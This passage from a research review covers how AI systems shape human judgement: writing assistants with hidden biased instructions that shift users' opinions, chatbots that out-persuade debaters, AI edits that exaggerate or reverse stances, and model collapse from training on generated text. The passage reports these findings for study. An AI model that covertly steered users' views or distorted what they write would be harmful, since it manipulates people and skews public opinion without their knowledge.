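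With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The scattered algorithm had no reliable effect on bias or error. In two follow-ups, 50 people worked through five blocks with only the biased algorithm, and another 50 did so with only the accurate one. The first group's bias grew with practice and reached 5.0 points, only a fifth of the algorithm's own bias. The second group's error fell by 3.6 points, and this improvement also grew with practice.

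Whether the AI increased or removed people's errors therefore depended on how accurate its answers were. The researchers gave the accurate algorithm the true percentages, whereas the network in the face experiment had only other people's guesses. Participants also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

Many social judgements have no agreed right answer. Glickman and Sharot asked 100 people to choose the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders, then showed them pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used commercial image generator. White men made up 85% of the pictures. After seeing the pictures three at a time, for a second and a half, participants chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed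 no such rise. Very brief exposure to these pictures therefore carried over into people's own choices, although the shift relative to Asian men fell just short of statistical significance.

Advice can also counteract a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who saw the faces of strangers and picked the character traits that fitted. The researchers measured each person's gender stereotyping first without advice, and then with traits that an AI had supposedly recommended. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each stranger based on the chosen traits. Stereotyped advice increased stereotyping, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated and effectively reversed it.

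Participants accepted advice that challenged stereotypes less readily than advice that confirmed them, though GPT-3.5's explanations narrowed the difference. A feedback loop that carried equal amounts of both would therefore still favour the stereotype. Participants could see the advice while they chose traits, so the results are evidence that they accepted it, but little evidence of how they would judge the next stranger on their own.

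### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Judging faces and dots relies more on perception than on opinion. The main evidence on opinions comes from studies of people who write with an AI assistant. Earlier experiments had found that biased suggestions can alter film and restaurant reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) first showed that such suggestions can also shift writers' opinions on a public issue.

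Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions tended to match the writer's view when it opposed the instructed one.

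Participants who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote alone. A critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. All participants then took an opinion survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The carry-over into survey answers, measured minutes after the writing, was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

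Some writers probably accepted the AI's suggestions because they wanted to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in posts moved by 0.38 when people wrote them in under 160 seconds, but they still moved by 0.20 when people took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the AI.

Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant considered its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have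 committed people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and even these answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant, apparently because some people misremembered their earlier opinion.

A later study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four others, *Science Advances*), measured opinions in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants.

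In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. On a five-point scale, those who saw AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote alone. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

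In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased AI assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who wrote with AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

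Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't show why opinions shifted. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from their own text. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. This last explanation best fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, though the suggestions may also have influenced what they wrote.

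Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) help explain why writers don't feel influenced by AI suggestions. One participant had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another recognised that the finished text had moved away from their original position, but was comfortable with that because they had been free to reject any suggestion. Participants also saw the suggestions as easy to change. Checking whether each sentence is acceptable lets writers control the sentences, but not which arguments come up.

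### Open argument and the effect of warnings

Current chatbots are also very effective at changing people's minds by arguing with them openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about British policies in text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. AI systems shifted it by about 4.6 points more than the debaters did. An AI limited to human message length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can supply. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

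Warnings work better against open argument than they did against autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their attitudes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice shown before conversations with a chatbot instructed to change people's views. The notice explained that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for did not clearly reduce the change further.

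These results are from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The chatbot also argued against most participants' starting position, so part of the shift may have occurred because extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again. This does not undermine the comparison, because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

The two results may differ because people in a conversation can treat the chatbot's claims as arguments from an interested party and give them less weight, while in co-writing the suggested claim continues their own sentence. This explanation is untested, since the experiments also used different models, topics and warnings. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in generative AI, but they did not test whether the notice also makes people resist accurate information.

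### What remains after weeks

Measuring people's opinions weeks before an experiment shows how far they moved, but a later survey is needed to show whether the change lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

How far AI conversations shift a person's opinion over time depends partly on how often they happen. Suppose 40% of any shift remains after each month. If a person has one conversation a month and each adds *d* points, the total shift would level off at *d*/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7*d*. With weekly conversations and the same rate of forgetting, about 80% remains from one week to the next, and the total would level off at nearly 5*d*. This calculation assumes that every conversation shifts the person's opinion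 in the same direction and by the same amount. Later conversations may well add less, because the person has already heard the arguments.

Changes in moral judgements may last at least as well. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one, using an index of how far people's judgements moved in the intended direction. The difference between the two was 0.11 immediately after the conversation and 0.13 two weeks later. But the later comparison included about 45 people, excluded two outliers, and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.043), so it supports some persistence but doesn't show that the effect grew.

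Studies that follow people over several weeks need a control group, because people's judgements change anyway. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. Individual ratings were so unstable that one person's score would have to move by more than 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed. A researcher who tracked a few chatbot users without a control group could easily mistake this instability for the chatbot's influence.

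People tend to use chatbots repeatedly, but most studies test a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of conversations in which people discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model over four weeks. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversation turns and measures of persuasion after each session. Researchers could use it to check whether the effects of successive conversations add up or wear off.

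### From the laboratory to society

The face experiment shows influence where people have little else to go on, since nobody has strong prior beliefs about an array of faces that disappears after half a second. Jakesch and colleagues likewise chose a topic on which few people hold entrenched views. They deliberately made their assistant far more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be, to find out what such a system could do, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended position. The later autocomplete experiment also found shifts in opinion on the death penalty and fracking, so the effect is harder to dismiss as limited to unfamiliar questions, but that experiment also used a deliberately biased model.

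In most of these experiments, participants also heard only from the AI. Outside the laboratory, people hear from friends, newspapers and opponents, some of whom will contradict it. Hackenburg's debaters competed with the AI for the best average result but never argued against it in front of the same person. Hearing competing views would probably weaken the AI's effect on any one person. Across a population, though, the opposing influences of friends and newspapers partly cancel out, while a bias in a widely used model pushes all its users in the same direction.

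People also choose which advice to use. Participants who disagreed with Jakesch's assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, and outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a chatbot can close it. Experiments that make everyone use the same assistant therefore overstate its effect on sceptics, and they may understate the effect on people who rely on chatbots every day. Distrust doesn't fully protect people, since participants' views in the autocomplete study shifted even when they had rejected every suggestion.

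Mor Naaman, a co-author of both co-writing studies, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote. A change in attitude does not reliably predict a change in vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Supplying information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting people to sign a petition.

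Writing is the behaviour that matters most for the feedback loop. In Jakesch's experiment, the assistant moved the opinions in people's posts by 0.5 standard deviations, but their answers in the later survey by only about 0.2. A developer who collected those posts as training text would overestimate how far the writers had changed their minds.

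## How AI editing changes what people say to one another

AI editing can change the view a person expresses in public even when her own opinion stays the same. If she asks a chatbot to polish a post and publishes the result after a quick look, the post may express a stronger view than hers, or a slightly different one. Readers then respond to it as her view. Co-writing can also change what the writer believes, as Jakesch's experiment showed.

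### What readers infer about the writer

Readers form a different impression of the same person when AI has helped with the writing, as Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

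A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry. These figures exclude AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. The distortion was largest, averaging 10.5 points across 20 scales, when the model had only a number to work from. It was still 4.8 points when the model rewrote a finished paragraph.

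Readers also acted on these impressions. In a game with real money, they entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.56 pence more out of 20. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than unassisted ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer, but there was no clear advantage where AI had changed that impression little. This may be because AI changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and weak paragraphs persuade poorly anyway.

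The distortion was hard to remove. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more or to reject the AI's version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The exaggeration fell to 3.4 points when the researchers trained a scoring model on readers' ratings and used it to choose, from several drafts, the one whose apparent stance was closest to the writer's. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so the toned-down drafts lost some of the qualities writers liked. Training an assistant on users' preferences would probably bring the exaggeration back.

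A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although peer reviewers have a reputation to protect and might be expected to check their writing more carefully than participants in an online study. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one review classed as AI-generated and one classed as human-written. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Authors and editors received those scores as a colleague's judgement. The detector can make mistakes, however, and reviewers who hand the job to AI may be more lenient anyway.

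### Edits that favour one side

When opinion is evenly split, edits that exaggerate the views on both sides cancel out, but edits that always push in one direction shift the average opinion. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for edits that push in one direction in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They told nine language models to improve human-written posts, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years, or to turn human-written arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump.

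The researchers used a set of five classifiers to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. All nine models introduced directional biases, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. It also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a tendency towards positive wording may explain part of the bias better than politics does.

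Tsirtsis and colleagues measured these shifts only in edits that kept the text on its original side, because a user would probably notice a reversal. But reversals were common, and most went in one direction. The table shows how often two of the models reversed a text, according to the classifiers.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
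|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some reversals look like misreadings. One user mocked the United Nations with the words "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small Ministral model missed the sarcasm and produced an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice.

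The classifiers correctly labeled about 87% of the original posts and 90% of the arguments. Random mistakes would not produce such lopsided figures, but a classifier that labels polite language as support might. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and its editing bias moved in the expected direction. They did not ask people to judge the edited posts.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write statements on the same topics and compared these with the models' editing biases. Across five of the models, the correlation was only 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in editing bias. For example, the models wrote favourably about atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

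Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar one-way shift in longer texts. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three companies' models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly, in many directions. The models changed it more, all in much the same direction, and often made the essays more favourable to the cars. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. For example, one student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

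### Distortion in writing and in reading

AI can also come between a finished text and its reader, for instance when someone asks a chatbot what an article argues. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested AI writing and reading together. They asked a model to write an argument of up to 100 words about a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax", expressing one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. Across 112 propositions, with 100 trials for each stance, none of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

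Recent models mostly changed how strong a view was, and seldom which side it was on. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. It switched sides in 1.8% of all trials. Every model exaggerated mild views more often than it toned down strong ones.

When AI editing exaggerates the views on both sides, it moves the average further toward the majority's side. Suppose 60 people mildly agree with a proposal (+1) and 40 mildly disagree (−1), so the average is +0.2. If editing makes every view sound strong (+2 or −2), the average doubles to +0.4, and a mild disagreement looks like a strong one.

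To separate GPT-5.4's writing errors from its reading errors, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 arguments it had written about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". All 20 arguments meant to express mild agreement came across as disagreement to most of the people, so the model had written them wrongly. People read the arguments meant to express mild disagreement as mild, but GPT-5.4 read them as strong, which was a reading error. Of the 20 arguments meant to be neutral, five took a side, and the model misread another 13.

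Individual annotators agreed with the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4, but the comparison favours the annotators because each one's own label counted towards the majority. A single proposition also can't show how to divide the blame in general, especially one that requires an AI to argue for its own abandonment. Picking one of five labels is a cruder task than summarising, where a model could keep some of the nuance.

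Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised its overall success from 59% to 64%, and giving it more time to reason raised this to 78%. But the extra reasoning lowered its success at preserving neutral stances from 72% to 61%.

AI help can also make texts less opinionated. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let a random 55 of them use a chatbot. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher in that group than among people who wrote without AI. Because these heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They could also request an essay without stating their view, whereas the models in Röttger's study always received the writer's position. Perhaps models exaggerate a stance when given one and hedge otherwise, but neither study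 tested this.

### How a shift spreads through a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. They adapted a model of social influence that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and in each round everyone updates as follows:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

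Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people keep on the view they started with. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post in the same way:

edited opinion = *m* × opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The AI leaves an opinion at the neutral point ν unchanged and pulls all others towards ν with strength 1 − *m*. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes opinion.

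With λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.8, ν = 0.8 and an average initial opinion of 0.5, editing moves the average post by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, to 0.56, before anyone has changed their mind. After people read the posts, the average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.542. Another round of posting, editing and reading brings it to about 0.566, and it finally settles at about 0.595, a shift of 0.095. The average post is then about 0.636, a shift of 0.136, which is still larger than the change in opinion.

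Each round adds *m*(1 − λ) = 0.56 times as much as the round before. This is the loop gain, and because it is below 1 the shift levels off. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the settled shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ))

which is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, in this example. The network amplifies the bias, in the sense that the settled shift exceeds the one-off shift, whenever *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. The table varies stubbornness and the strength of editing, with ν and the initial average unchanged.

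| λ | *m* | One-off shift | Settled shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.193 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 2.1 |

Stubborn people reduce the bias. Weaker editing produces a smaller total shift, but that shift is a larger multiple of the effect of a single edit. Tests of single edits will therefore underestimate the eventual effect most when the bias is hardest to detect.

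The simple version assumes that editing always draws opinions together, which does not fit the evidence that AI makes writers seem more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also simulated a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, using curves fitted to Gemma's edits. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was greatest when people were not stubborn and started out almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. In the simple version, the ratio of the shift to the one-off bias cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would take a λ of about 0.1 or less. The 8.9 is an extreme case, and no one has measured the effect on a real platform.

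The AI is never retrained and edits every round of posts in the same way, so this feedback loop runs among people. The model of the loop leaves out any effect of an edited post on its own writer, which would probably add to the shift, and any suspicion among readers, which would reduce it.

The equations also have no term for facts. Only people's initial opinions counteract the AI's influence, and they do so equally whether they are right or wrong. In the worked example, the loop would create an error of 0.095 if the truth were 0.5, but would remove about a third of the group's initial error if the truth were 0.8.

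### One guideline in Grok's instructions

The same equations apply when AI doesn't edit a post but changes how readers understand it. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to give background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok with the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok gave three background claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to classify which side each claim supported.

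For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the stance and 4% opposed it. A statistical model that accounted for repeated measurements estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

X's instructions include four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. One guideline is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular views). Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

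The posts were all from 2016 and on a single topic, and the researchers reproduced the feature instead of testing it live on X. They did not check whether the claims were true, so the imbalance doesn't prove that Grok misinformed anyone. It does show how easily a platform can tilt what its users read. A single guideline created this bias, while Röttger's 113-word instruction to preserve a writer's stance barely reduced another. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law probably permits such biases, because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act clearly treats them as a systemic risk.

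### Do assisted texts become more alike?

Editing can also make different people's texts more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays may converge in their claims, themes and examples as well as in their phrasing. These don't always converge together. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. It also describes controlled experiments by two other teams. Padmakumar and He found that co-writing with a model made different people's argumentative essays more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-supplied ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

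In a 2025 study by Agarwal and others, cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, AI assistance moved writing from different cultures towards Western styles. AI editing may also make an individual's style harder to recognise. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring this by training a program to identify authors from their own messages, then testing it on AI-rewritten versions. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, for example, the "idiolect erasure rate" is 30 percentage points. The rate depends on the program and the texts as well as the assistant, so it can't rank assistants in general.

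Readers' impressions of writers also converge. In Röttger's study, AI made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18 points more confident but added only about 3 points for those who already sounded confident. The spread of ratings narrowed on 22 of 29 measures. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* suggests that using several different assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas. It may not make their stance or tone much more varied, though, because Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never significantly distorted impressions in opposite directions on the same measure.

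Other findings suggest that homogenisation depends on how people use AI. In Abdulhai's experiment, heavy users' essays closely resembled one another and were unlike anything people had written alone. Essays by people who used the chatbot only for information or advice were about as varied as those written without it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment can't prove that light use is harmless.

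In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) assigned native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors without AI, with ideas supplied by AI, or with AI help only in explaining a metaphor they had thought of themselves. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others on the same topic. AI-supplied ideas made the metaphors clearly more alike. When AI only helped with the explanation, the metaphors remained about as varied as those written without AI (*p* = 0.52 for the difference).

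When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, however, the AI-polished texts were also more alike than those written without AI. Polishing preserved the variety of ideas but made their expression more uniform. This result comes from a preprint about short metaphors and may not hold for political posts, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that polishing can change the position a text expresses.

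The timing of AI help may matter for the same reason. Dong and Yakura cite work by Qin and others (2025) and by Zhong and others (2026) in which people kept more original ideas if they thought independently before turning to a model. But writers have a reason to ask for ideas first, because independent judges rated people who used AI's ideas as more creative, even though those ideas made the writing less varied overall. Among non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language, however, both individual ratings and collective variety improved.

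## What happens to models retrained on AI output

The link from training data to the next model is the easiest part of the loop to study in a laboratory. A researcher can have a model write text, train a new model on it and repeat the process many times, without waiting for the public to react. Nearly all the experiments use data that a model wrote without human help, so the results show only the effect of training models on model output.

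### How rare content disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content first and quality later. It happens in steps:

1. A developer trains a model on a finite sample of human text, which contains little or none of the rarest content.
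2. The model writes the training text for its successor. This text is also a finite sample, and by chance it leaves out more of the rare content.
3. The successor never sees the missing content and, unless it has another source, can't produce it.
4. The successor's own output leaves out a little more, so the losses add up.

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Collapse can be worse if the model is too simple to represent the text or if the training procedure fits the model badly.

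*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) works out the mathematics of the sampling step. Suppose a word makes up a share *p* of the current text, and a model writes *M* new words at random in the same proportions. The chance that the word is absent from the new text is (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *M* is 10,000, the word appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%.

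The word appears once in another 37% of samples and two or more times in the remaining 26%, so it still appears once on average and its expected share doesn't change. Riis calls this drift, because nothing in the process favours or disfavours the word. Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how small populations lose rare gene variants. The loss is permanent because a word with a count of zero can't be drawn again. In this example, the chance that the word has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. When it survives ten rounds, it appears about six times on average, which keeps the overall average at one.

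Riis ran this process on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a trigram model, which chooses each word based on counts of what followed the previous two in its training text. When each round replaced all the text, 41% to 47% of distinct words survived 12 rounds, but only 17% to 21% of distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence disappears if any of its words does, or if its words never appear together in that order again.

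Drift can also remove errors. When Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text, the variants became less common over the rounds and the standard spellings became more common. Rare but correct words also disappeared.

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured performance by perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and training on generated text made the score 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, performance fell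 only slightly, although they also trained those models for twice as long.

Drift was one cause in this experiment, and the way the models generated text was another. They wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of drawing words at random, and so favours common content in every round.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov's main experiment discarded the old text after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested what they consider a more realistic case, in which developers keep the old text and add the new. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors increased from round to round. When the output was added to all the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. Models trained on datasets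 that grew at the same rate but contained only the models' own output still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit came partly from keeping the original stories and not just from having more text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original dataset can help even when that dataset is AI-generated.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first fit has an expected error of

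*c* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of input variables and *T* is the number of data points added per round. If new data replace old, the error after *n* rounds is *c* × *n*. If data accumulate, it is

*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds *c* × π²/6, or about 1.64*c*. The *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much squared error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100*c* with replacement and 1.63*c* with accumulation.

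The bound applies to random noise, which partly cancels out between rounds, but not to errors that always go in the same direction, like the one-sided edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. Suppose each model's output leans further to one side than its training text by *b*. Under accumulation, the same weights give a total lean of *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which is 1.9*b* after 10 rounds and 4.2*b* after 100. Keeping old data therefore makes the lean grow much more slowly than under replacement, where it reaches 9*b* and 99*b*, but it still has no upper limit.

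Accumulation was also less effective with images. In a sequence of models that generated faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Mixtures of human and generated text

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser's result. It proves, for simplified models, that mixing real data with synthetic data (data produced by a model) does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop further progress.

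The two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as errors growing without limit over many rounds, while *Strong Model Collapse* defines it as more data failing to bring errors down as far as clean data would. Errors can stop growing without ever going away. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a count of eight definitions in the literature.

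Other theoretical work looks at how much data each round of training needs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the sample gets larger. It proves that the sample must grow every round to prevent collapse, and that if the estimates are unbiased, it must grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. This fits a calculation by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which errors still rise, though slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. For mixtures of real and synthetic data, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the maximum amount of synthetic data that still lets models eventually avoid collapse.

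Real training sets also gain new human text over time. Le (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* by replacing the training text every round with a fixed mixture of fresh human text and the previous model's output. The table shows how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) remained in the training text, compared with the first round. The human text came from Darwin for the trigram model, which ran for 12 rounds, and from Wikipedia for OPT-125m, which ran for 10.

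| Fresh human text in each round | Rare words left, trigram model | Rare words left, OPT-125m | Final perplexity, OPT-125m (47 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 89% | 52 |

Adding fresh text stopped the decline but did not restore everything. With 10% fresh text, the fresh part contained only 15% as many of Darwin's rare words as the first round's text. The other rare words that survived were copied from the previous model's output. When Le also kept all the earlier text, no rare words disappeared.

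It is less clear whether a collapsed model can recover. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery nearly impossible, but *Learning by Surprise* (2024) cites work by Bohacek and Farid in which further training on only human-made images reversed an image model's collapse. Recovery may depend on whether the developer still has clean data.

### How publishing rules shape text

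Drift applies to all texts alike, but editors, ranking systems and the people who assemble training data keep only some. Riis calls this "selection" and shows that its effect depends on the rule for what gets published.

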